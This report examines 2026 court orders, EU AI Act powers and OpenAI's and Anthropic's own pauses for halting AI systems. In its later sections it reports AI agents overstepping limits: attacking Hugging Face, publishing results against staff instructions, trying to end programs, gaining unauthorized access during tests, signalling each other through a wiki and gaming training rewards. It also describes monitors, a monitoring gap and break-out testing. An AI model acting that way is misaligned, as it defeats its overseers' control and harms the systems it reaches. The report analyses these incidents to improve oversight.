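In the third case, a court halted a government measure against an AI company. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government rejected any restrictions. On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, labeled the company a "supply chain risk" and directed that no military contractor, supplier or partner do business with it. A March 3 letter formalized the designation.

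Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction 27 days after the two directives. According to the law firm Jones Walker, she found the company likely to succeed on three grounds: the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, denied it due process, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act. In the opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin criticizes the government for giving the company no notice or chance to respond. She also found that the Pentagon had disregarded Congress's requirement to consider less intrusive measures before making such a designation.

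Anthropic would have found it much harder to make the same arguments against the Fable 5 order three months later, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge's power to ask whether the government considered a narrower halt therefore depends heavily on which statute the government uses.

The Pentagon argued that Trump's and Hegseth's online posts had no legal force and so could not cause irreparable harm, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026). This argument also weakens the case against an injunction, because if the posts had no legal force, an order not to enforce them would hardly burden the government.

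Lin's order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026) forbids officials to apply or enforce the two directives and the designation, or to issue instructions that carry them out. It also stays the effective date of Hegseth's directive and the designation, under a provision that lets courts postpone agency action during a lawsuit. The order follows the distinction drawn in *Nken* between an injunction, which restricts what officials may do, and a stay, which suspends the measures themselves.

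Lin set no calendar date for the end of the injunction, which applies "pending final resolution of this action or further order of this Court". Either party can ask the judge to change the order, and it should eventually end with the case. The measure in Lutnick's Fable 5 letter also had no fixed end date, applying "until further notice", but only his department could end it.

Lin also specified that the government did not have to use Anthropic's products and could move to another supplier, as long as it followed the usual law. Her order restored the position as it stood on February 27, before the directives. She set the bond at $100.

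Lin delayed the order by seven days, as Chesney had done, but this time the delay ran out and the injunction took effect on April 2. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A second case was already under way in Washington, D.C., because the government had relied on two statutes and challenges under them go to different courts. On April 8 the federal appeals court there refused Anthropic's request to suspend the supply chain designation while it considered that case. Jones Walker stresses that this was not an appeal from Lin's decision, which remained in force. The designation was therefore suspended under one statute but not the other. Customers may still be reluctant to deal with a company in this position, even after it wins an injunction.

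### Describing the act and checking compliance

The three judges described what they were forbidding in different terms. Chesney specified a product and a place (programs in Comet and the password-protected part of Amazon), which an engineer can turn into a rule for the software. But her definition would not have covered the same agent in a separate Perplexity app, so a company could have evaded the order by moving the agent. The Amsterdam judge forbade a result, a person shown undressed without their consent, however Grok produces the image. This protection is wider, but it also requires xAI to block some lawful images. Lin named particular government documents and also forbade any other step to carry them out, which made it harder for officials to reissue the same measures under a new title.

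Courts can describe an AI system's behaviour quite narrowly, but the operator can apply the description only if it refers to something the system can detect. For example, Comet can detect that it is on an Amazon page, but Grok cannot detect that someone in a photograph lives in Utrecht.

All three judges required the restrained party to report on its own compliance. Perplexity had to file a declaration within 30 days of the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the administrative stay. xAI and X had to explain to Offlimits in writing how they had complied. The US government had to certify its compliance and describe its steps by April 6, four days after the injunction took effect.

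Outsiders can check some of these statements much more easily than others. Anyone with access to Grok can ask it for a forbidden image, as Offlimits did before the hearing. One success shows that the safeguards have failed, but even a hundred refusals don't show that they work, since a differently worded request might succeed. Nor can outsiders lawfully test the ban on sexual images of children by trying to produce them. Offlimits has a financial reason to keep looking for violations, because under Dutch law the daily penalty goes to the party that won the order and falls due without a new judgment. An American claimant would have to bring contempt proceedings first.

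Amazon would have had more trouble detecting violations, because an agent that looks like Chrome leaves few signs of them. Chesney could have addressed this by ordering Perplexity to make Comet identify itself whenever the agent was in control. Amazon could easily have checked compliance from its records of visits, and the order would have been narrower in its terms than a ban. But Amazon would no doubt have used the identifier to block the agent at once, so Perplexity might have lost just as much access as under a ban.

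Compliance with Lin's order is the hardest to check from outside because it depends on officials' reasons. The order allows an agency to drop Anthropic for a cheaper supplier but not to carry out Trump's directive, and the canceled contract looks the same in both cases. Anthropic would need internal messages or testimony to find out why an agency canceled.

American judges sometimes appoint an outside expert, called a special master, to monitor compliance with a complicated order. A special master with technical staff could have examined Comet's code or privately tested an image generator with thousands of requests, without relying on the company's own account. The expense would be hard to justify for an order that lasts a few weeks, but interim orders can last much longer. The Ninth Circuit took almost five months to decide the Comet appeal, even after expediting the case.

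## The European Union's powers to restrict an AI system or model

Italy's Garante stopped ChatGPT in 2023 under data protection law because the European Union did not yet have a law on AI. The AI Act now lets regulators restrict AI directly, with one procedure for AI systems and another for general-purpose models. AI systems are finished products, such as an app or the bank's payment agent. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their own products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, handles models through its AI Office, and national authorities handle most systems.

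The division changed in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gave the AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and over systems built into very large online platforms. ChatGPT and Grok therefore come under the AI Office. If Italian officials wanted to stop ChatGPT under the AI Act, they would have to ask the AI Office, which has up to four months to tell them whether it will act. A national authority would still oversee the bank's agent, because the bank built it on another company's model.

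### Article 79 and risky systems

Suppose a small Dutch company sells an app that undresses people in photographs, using a model from another developer. The Digital Omnibus bans such apps from December 2, 2026. The Dutch authority would follow the steps in the European Commission's *Article 79*, an online copy of that part of the Act:

1. The authority evaluates the app if it has sufficient reason to think the app endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.
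2. If the app breaks the AI Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority chooses the deadline, up to a maximum of 15 working days.
3. If the company does not do enough in that time, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the app in the Netherlands. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, and says how long the measure will last.
4. The Commission and the other countries' authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the Act prohibits that kind of system, as it does here. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries restrict the app too.

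If someone objects, the Commission consults the Dutch authority and the company and decides whether the measure was justified. Under Article 81 of the Act, the Commission must decide within six months of the notification, or within 60 days for a prohibited system. If it finds the measure unjustified, the Netherlands must withdraw the measure.

Inaction can therefore extend a provisional measure across the EU, whereas it would have ended the Garante's order on ChatGPT.

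Article 79 refers to the EU's general rules on checking products, which give a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts against it. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then let the company respond as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

The main weakness of this procedure in 2026 is that it normally requires a breach of the Act. According to a recital quoted by Springlex, an unofficial website of EU legislation, the procedure is meant for high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that violate the transparency rules. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. If a recruitment tool unfairly rejects disabled applicants before then, the authority may have to rely on discrimination law instead. Another article of the Act covers high-risk systems that are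 dangerous even though they comply with it, but it is unclear whether authorities can use that article before the requirements apply.

### Articles 92 and 93 and general-purpose models

The Commission has stronger powers over models that pose a "systemic risk". A model falls into this group if it reaches a defined level of capability or the Commission designates it, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains. These risks include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

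The Commission usually begins by asking the developer for information. If the answers don't show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the AI Act. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about testing and safeguards before asking for access to the model. The Act sets no time limit for the evaluation.

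Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can then ask the developer to meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It can also ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses any of these requests.

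Before making a request, the AI Office may hold another dialogue. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

Read literally, Article 93 makes it easier for the Commission to ask a developer to withdraw a model than to ask for a better filter. The Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but it can ask for a withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect the Commission to explain why a filter was not enough. The Commission could also ask for a narrow restriction, such as switching off one feature in Europe.

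A restriction under Article 93 applies only to the supply of a model on the EU market. It would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing them internally. The duty to reduce systemic risks also covers risks from a model's development, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Better safeguards during testing might therefore help more than a recall in such an incident.

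### The rules on urgent measures and replies

The Commission published draft rules for its enforcement proceedings in March 2026 and took comments until April 9, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). It adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on July 20. The regulation entered into force on August 10, eight days after the Commission's powers over models began.

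The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that a breach appears likely before a full investigation. This power suits a quick and narrow halt better than Article 93 does, because the Commission can order any suitable measure without first completing an evaluation.

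The regulation does not say how long interim measures may last, whether the developer may respond first, or when the Commission must review them. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the Commission to limit interim measures to a set period, which it can renew. A similar rule for AI would have made these measures strictly temporary.

A developer might also argue that the Commission had no authority to give itself this power. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the AI Act that let it set detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Neither Article 92 nor Article 93 mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it ask a developer to withdraw a model, so the regulation only sets out how it does so in an emergency. It could also cite *Camera Care*, a 1980 competition case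 in which the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures although the legislation did not mention them. No court has yet ruled on the question for AI.

The rules on the right to reply are much more precise when the Commission plans a fine. It must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of up to 50 pages. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reported that the draft allowed only 14 days. The developer can also see the documents behind the findings, and can ask for more time if it gives reasons.

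This detailed right does not extend to interim measures or to a request under Article 93, although losing the whole European market could cost a developer far more than a fine of 3 percent of its turnover. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a general right to be heard before an authority takes a measure against them. But the Charter doesn't specify how many days they must be given, and the Commission may argue that an emergency leaves no time for a hearing.

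### Challenges before the EU courts

A developer can challenge a binding decision of the Commission before the General Court in Luxembourg, but under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the decision normally stays in force during the case. The same article lets the court suspend the decision if circumstances require it. Article 279 lets the court order any other interim measures it considers necessary, so a judge could perhaps keep a model available to hospitals while the rest of a ban stayed in force.

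The developer must show that its case is reasonably strong at first sight and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. Lost revenue rarely counts as irreparable harm, and an American developer that could still sell its model everywhere else would struggle to argue that a European ban threatened its survival. The judge also weighs the developer's interests against those of the public.

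In September 2023, during a dispute over the Digital Services Act, the president of the General Court temporarily suspended Amazon's obligation to publish an archive of its advertisements. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed this decision in March 2024. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but he gave more weight to the public interest in applying the law without years of delay. A judge might weigh the interests the same way in a case about a dangerous AI model.

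The Dutch company with the undressing app would challenge the order in a Dutch court instead, because a Dutch authority issued it. Dutch law would determine whether the challenge suspended the order.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers over models took effect on August 2, less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) quoted an official who said the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers. Researchers and civil society groups urged the office to use its powers early.

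The first formal requests for information went out later that month, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety and security, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

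On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. A few days earlier, the Commission had confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

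By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports an open letter urging the EU to move from information requests to evaluations, market removal and fines. The Commission does not appear to have restricted any model by early December, four months after it gained the power to do so.

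A market restriction might have done little about incidents like those at Hugging Face and on the wiki. Restricting an American model could also be politically risky. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine against Google. But because of the long exchange of questions, nobody has yet tested how quickly the Commission could act in an emergency.

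### An urgent risk on days 1, 14 and 60

Suppose a model with systemic risk is available across Europe from its developer's servers. On a Monday, a security firm shows that the model writes code that shuts down hospital computers, and two hospitals have already lost their systems. The same day, the Dutch authority finishes evaluating the undressing app and finds that it breaks the Act. The table shows what each authority could do, counting that Monday as day 1.

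| Day | The model | The undressing app |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Commission can order interim measures, up to removal from the EU market, if the developer appears to have broken the Act. | The Dutch authority can order the company to withdraw the app. In an urgent case it need not hear the company first. |
| 14 | Any interim measures can continue. The AI Office may be evaluating the model. | If the authority set a short deadline and the company missed it, the app may already be banned in the Netherlands. If it set the maximum, the company still has about a week. |
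| 60 | The Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, if the evaluation has confirmed it. It may instead have made the developer's own promises binding. | If the authority banned the app by day 22 and nobody objected within 30 days, other countries must restrict it too. If someone objected, the Commission may have until about day 82 to decide. |

A fine would come much later than a halt. Even if the Commission sent its preliminary findings on the first day, the developer would have until at least day 22 to answer.

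The app's timetable is fairly predictable once the authority finishes its evaluation, although the Act does not limit how long the evaluation takes. The model's timetable depends almost entirely on the Commission. An interim order from day 1 could still be in force on day 60 even if the Commission had not completed an evaluation, held a hearing or set a condition for restarting.

The regulation allows the Commission to fill these gaps in the order itself, but does not require it to. On day 1 the Commission could tell the developer to block requests for code that attacks computer networks, and to remove the whole model only if the block failed. It could limit the order to 30 days, hear from the developer in the first week, and agree to lift the order once outside testers could no longer get such code from the model.

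## Pauses that AI developers imposed on themselves in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused parts of their own work by the time the European Commission sent its first formal questions in August. Most of these pauses affected training, which for a large language model has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as repairing a program, and a grader supplies the rewards. Developers call each practice task, together with its tools and grader, an environment. Reinforcement learning is more immediately dangerous because the model takes actions on computers and may reach systems outside the developer's barriers.

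The facts in this table come mostly from the two companies.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | What allows the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model for long tasks | Unauthorized actions during internal use | Staff access to the model | Other models | Ended some weeks before July 20 | Replays of earlier failures with new safeguards |
| OpenAI: summer training pause | The attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release | Other research and customer products | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until August 28 | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
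| OpenAI: September pause | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Models already on sale | September 20 to October 1 | Break-out tests, repairs and no live internet |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | The public release planned for October | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | From late September, with no end date | Meeting OpenAI's own safety standards |
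| Anthropic: hacking tests | Unauthorized access to real systems during tests | Partners' tests of unreleased models and, briefly, Anthropic's own | Public models | Ended by August 31 | New rules for partners, isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training | The same incidents | Higher-risk environments | Other training | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 | A new monitor and, for some, manual review |
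| Anthropic: next pretraining | No incident | The start of pretraining | Current models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment |

### OpenAI's pauses before September

The research model in the first row could work on one problem for days, and during internal use it sometimes ignored limits that staff had set. In one case it published its results on a public website after staff had told it to report them only inside the company. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitor that can pause a task until the user has looked at it. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity.

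That judgment is open to doubt. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to end every program on a machine that it had permission to end, and this did no harm only because the command timed out. An outside reviewer might have rated the case as more serious. OpenAI also warns that the model may not repeat its misbehavior in a replay, so an uneventful replay is weak evidence that the monitor works. Restoring only limited access was the better precaution. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

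After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then examined each research project separately, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, many projects involving Astra, its next flagship model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research had priority.

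OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On August 7, it had judged that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

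OpenAI had meanwhile built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test gives models very hard tasks and checks whether they try to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI based the test on an incident it already understood and had trained Astra to respect such limits.

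OpenAI also adopted a standing rule for pausing work. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

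The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and tool use for all of OpenAI's most capable models. It began on September 20, after a configuration error let a model in training reach the internet, and ended 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23, so anyone relying on its announcements would have thought the pause lasted three weeks longer than it did.

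Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. A few services still connected those systems to the outside for purposes such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its shutdown systems. Models now practice on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet.

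Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting off the internet was worth the burden for a company acting alone. He thought it would practically require research teams to move into the data centers, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The stored pages seem to have made the change more practical than he expected.

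OpenAI says it will keep internet access off during frontier model training until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those improvements. Malaysia's regulator and California's motor vehicle department used similarly open-ended wording, but they were judging someone else's product, while OpenAI sets its own condition and decides whether it has met it.

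The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They did a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and published their findings on October 22. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

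OpenAI had defended its systems partly by arguing that its agents found no easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors. METR and Redwood had found a gap in that monitoring, which is a good reason for outsiders to check the evidence before a restart. OpenAI may have fixed the weaknesses they found before October 1, so their review does not show that the restart was unsafe.

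In early September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to act as its developers intended, and praised it for staying within its authorized scope. By the end of the month, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its scope in internal tests and that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company was holding back.

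A delayed release is much easier to verify than a training pause, because customers can see whether a model is on sale but not whether OpenAI is training one.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic stopped partners' hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own, after three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. It disclosed the incidents on July 30. The models were running without their usual safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities, and an outside partner had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet.

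Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that both kinds of test were running again by August 31. The company had asked partners to keep tests off the internet by default, check the barriers before each evaluation, tell the model exactly what it may attack, and use a monitor that ends the test if the model goes beyond those targets. A long pause would also have been risky, because Anthropic uses these tests to find out how dangerous a model is.

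Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August. Some environments stayed off until a person could review them, and others until an improved monitor was ready. Anthropic did not give the dates of the pause or the number of environments. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the company's account, notes that Anthropic disclosed little about the pause and takes it to be smaller than OpenAI's two-week stop.

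Anthropic gave more detail about an earlier freeze, in April 2026, when it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. By that spring it was producing environments faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating, and some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The company found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and reinstated each of those only after repairing it. It has since found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks, so some faulty environments stayed in use.

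To test the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the company's choice of what to freeze, though Anthropic ran the experiment and used another language model to simulate the computer systems. The freeze did not prevent the July incidents. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment that severe.

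As part of a security push in spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its former work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not specify the criteria in its account of the push.

No incident triggered the November delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was postponing pretraining of its next generation of models by at least six weeks because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security first (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from work on more capable models to projects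 such as alignment. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), the company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones.

Stopping before an incident avoids the kind of harm that triggered most of the other pauses. But "a higher standard" is harder to measure than a delay until January. If the security work is unfinished in January, Anthropic could wait longer under the words "at least", but it would not have to.

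### What the companies had promised

Many frontier developers publish a safety policy describing what they will do as their models become more dangerous. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three companies' policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

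These promises depend on what a model can do, but most of the 2026 pauses followed something a model had done. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to restrict work on Astra once the model might be Critical. It is less clear that the framework required the stop after the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra, or the September pause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy, covers models the company has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally, so it would mostly not cover a model still in training.

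OpenAI can also change its requirements. According to AiNews, OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework during the summer slowdown. OpenAI had good reasons to do so, since it had not anticipated the attack when it wrote the policy. But changing its promises during the pause would have made it harder for outsiders to judge whether OpenAI had kept them.

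In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped to add safety measures while others carried on without them.

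This argument has some force, because if the most careful company stops and the others do not, less careful companies will lead AI development. But the exception removes most of the promise, since Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead. Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. When competition is that close, companies are also most tempted to cut corners, and a promise to stop would be most useful.

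The news outlet Transformer titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic went on to pause several times that year, including the six-week delay, even though its rivals were close behind. The company was therefore more willing to pause than its new policy suggested. But it had not promised these pauses, so it could have ended any of them early without breaking its word.

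### Safety cases before training continues

On September 28, while its own training was stopped, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use such reports.

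The main claim in a safety case for the bank's agent might be that the agent can pay new suppliers without sending much money to forgers. The evidence could be the outside laboratory's test and a rule that staff approve every large payment in case the agent misses a forgery. A reviewer could ask whether the laboratory's forgeries resemble real ones, and whether busy staff read what they approve.

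OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because new behavior appears at each level of capability. It still suggests some strict procedures, which IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes in Chinese. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

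Another suggestion is that developers should be able to trace how a faulty model has helped train others, for instance by generating their data or grading their answers, so that they can undo the effects. Otherwise a company could stop one model while its faults persisted in those it helped train.

The individual veto is good because a single worried manager could stop a run without persuading the others. But all these managers work for the company that wants to finish the training, and some lead the research. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They would not have applied to staff use of the model for long tasks, or to the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

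By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The board committee is further removed from the training teams but still part of the organization.

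Buhl and colleagues think safety cases could be used in government regulation as well as in companies' own rules. A safety case would be a much stronger condition for restarting training if a regulator or an independent reviewer could read it and test its evidence first. Before the company relied on its monitoring, such a reviewer might have discovered the gap that METR and Redwood found.

### Speed, scope and competition

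OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research project's models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams do not each need to build their own.

Developers also know which part to stop, so Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike the Commerce Department in June, could pause particular environments or projects and leave the rest running. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and had found ways to game its rewards. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the behavior appeared. An outside authority probably would not have noticed this in time or known how far back to go.

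Competition affects how long a company is willing to wait. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI had stopped without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable precautions, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Eleven days may have been enough to make the necessary repairs, or it may have been as long as OpenAI felt it could wait given the competition. Outsiders would need to see the evidence behind the restart to know which.

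## Proposals for developers to pause together

A developer that pauses alone gives its rivals time to get ahead, which is why Anthropic weakened its promise to pause and why OpenAI called for common standards after its September halt. Several proposals would have developers pause together. Under some, one dangerous model would trigger a halt on similar work everywhere. Others would pause development generally, without requiring a fault in a particular model.

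### Why neither company stops first

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models. Each must choose to continue training or pause for three months and improve its safeguards. The table shows each company's score for each outcome, with Alder's first.

| | Birch pauses | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alder pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alder and Birch would both rather pause together and score 3 each than race and score 1 each. But if Birch pauses, Alder can score 4 by continuing and taking Birch's customers. If Birch continues, Alder scores 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Alder therefore does better by continuing in either case. The same is true for Birch, so both continue. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies.

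A promise to pause changes these scores only if there is a penalty for breaking it. If the penalty is more than 1 point, each company does better by pausing, whatever the other does. If the companies detect only half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 2 points.

The problem is easier to solve if the companies are afraid enough of an accident. Suppose racing ahead alone is worth only 2 points, because a more powerful model might escape Alder's control. Alder then wants to pause as long as Birch does, and no penalty is needed. Alder only has to believe that Birch is more likely than not to pause, so reliable checks could be enough.

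Because a pause is temporary, a company also risks less by joining one. If Alder discovers after a week that Birch is still training, Alder can resume, having lost only a week instead of three months. Alder's risk depends on how quickly it can detect a violation.

### A pause that begins with a failed test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which one model's failure stops work at several companies. It has five steps:

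1. Someone tests every frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to develop a biological weapon.
2. If Alder's model fails, Alder stops training it and does not release it. Alder also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. Birch and the other developers learn of the failure and stop the same kinds of work on their own similar models.
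4. Alder isolates the model, investigates why it failed, and tries to make it safer. It also prepares controls, such as releasing the model in stages or without internet access.
5. The companies resume once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

Alaga and Schuett do not define how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as "similar". They mention design, size, training data and computing power as possible measures of similarity. The choice of measure affects how many models a pause covers. If Alder's model learned about pathogens from a certain collection of papers, developers may need to pause only the models trained on those papers. If the capability appeared because the model was very large, every model of that size might have it, and the halt becomes close to a general pause.

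The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who runs it.

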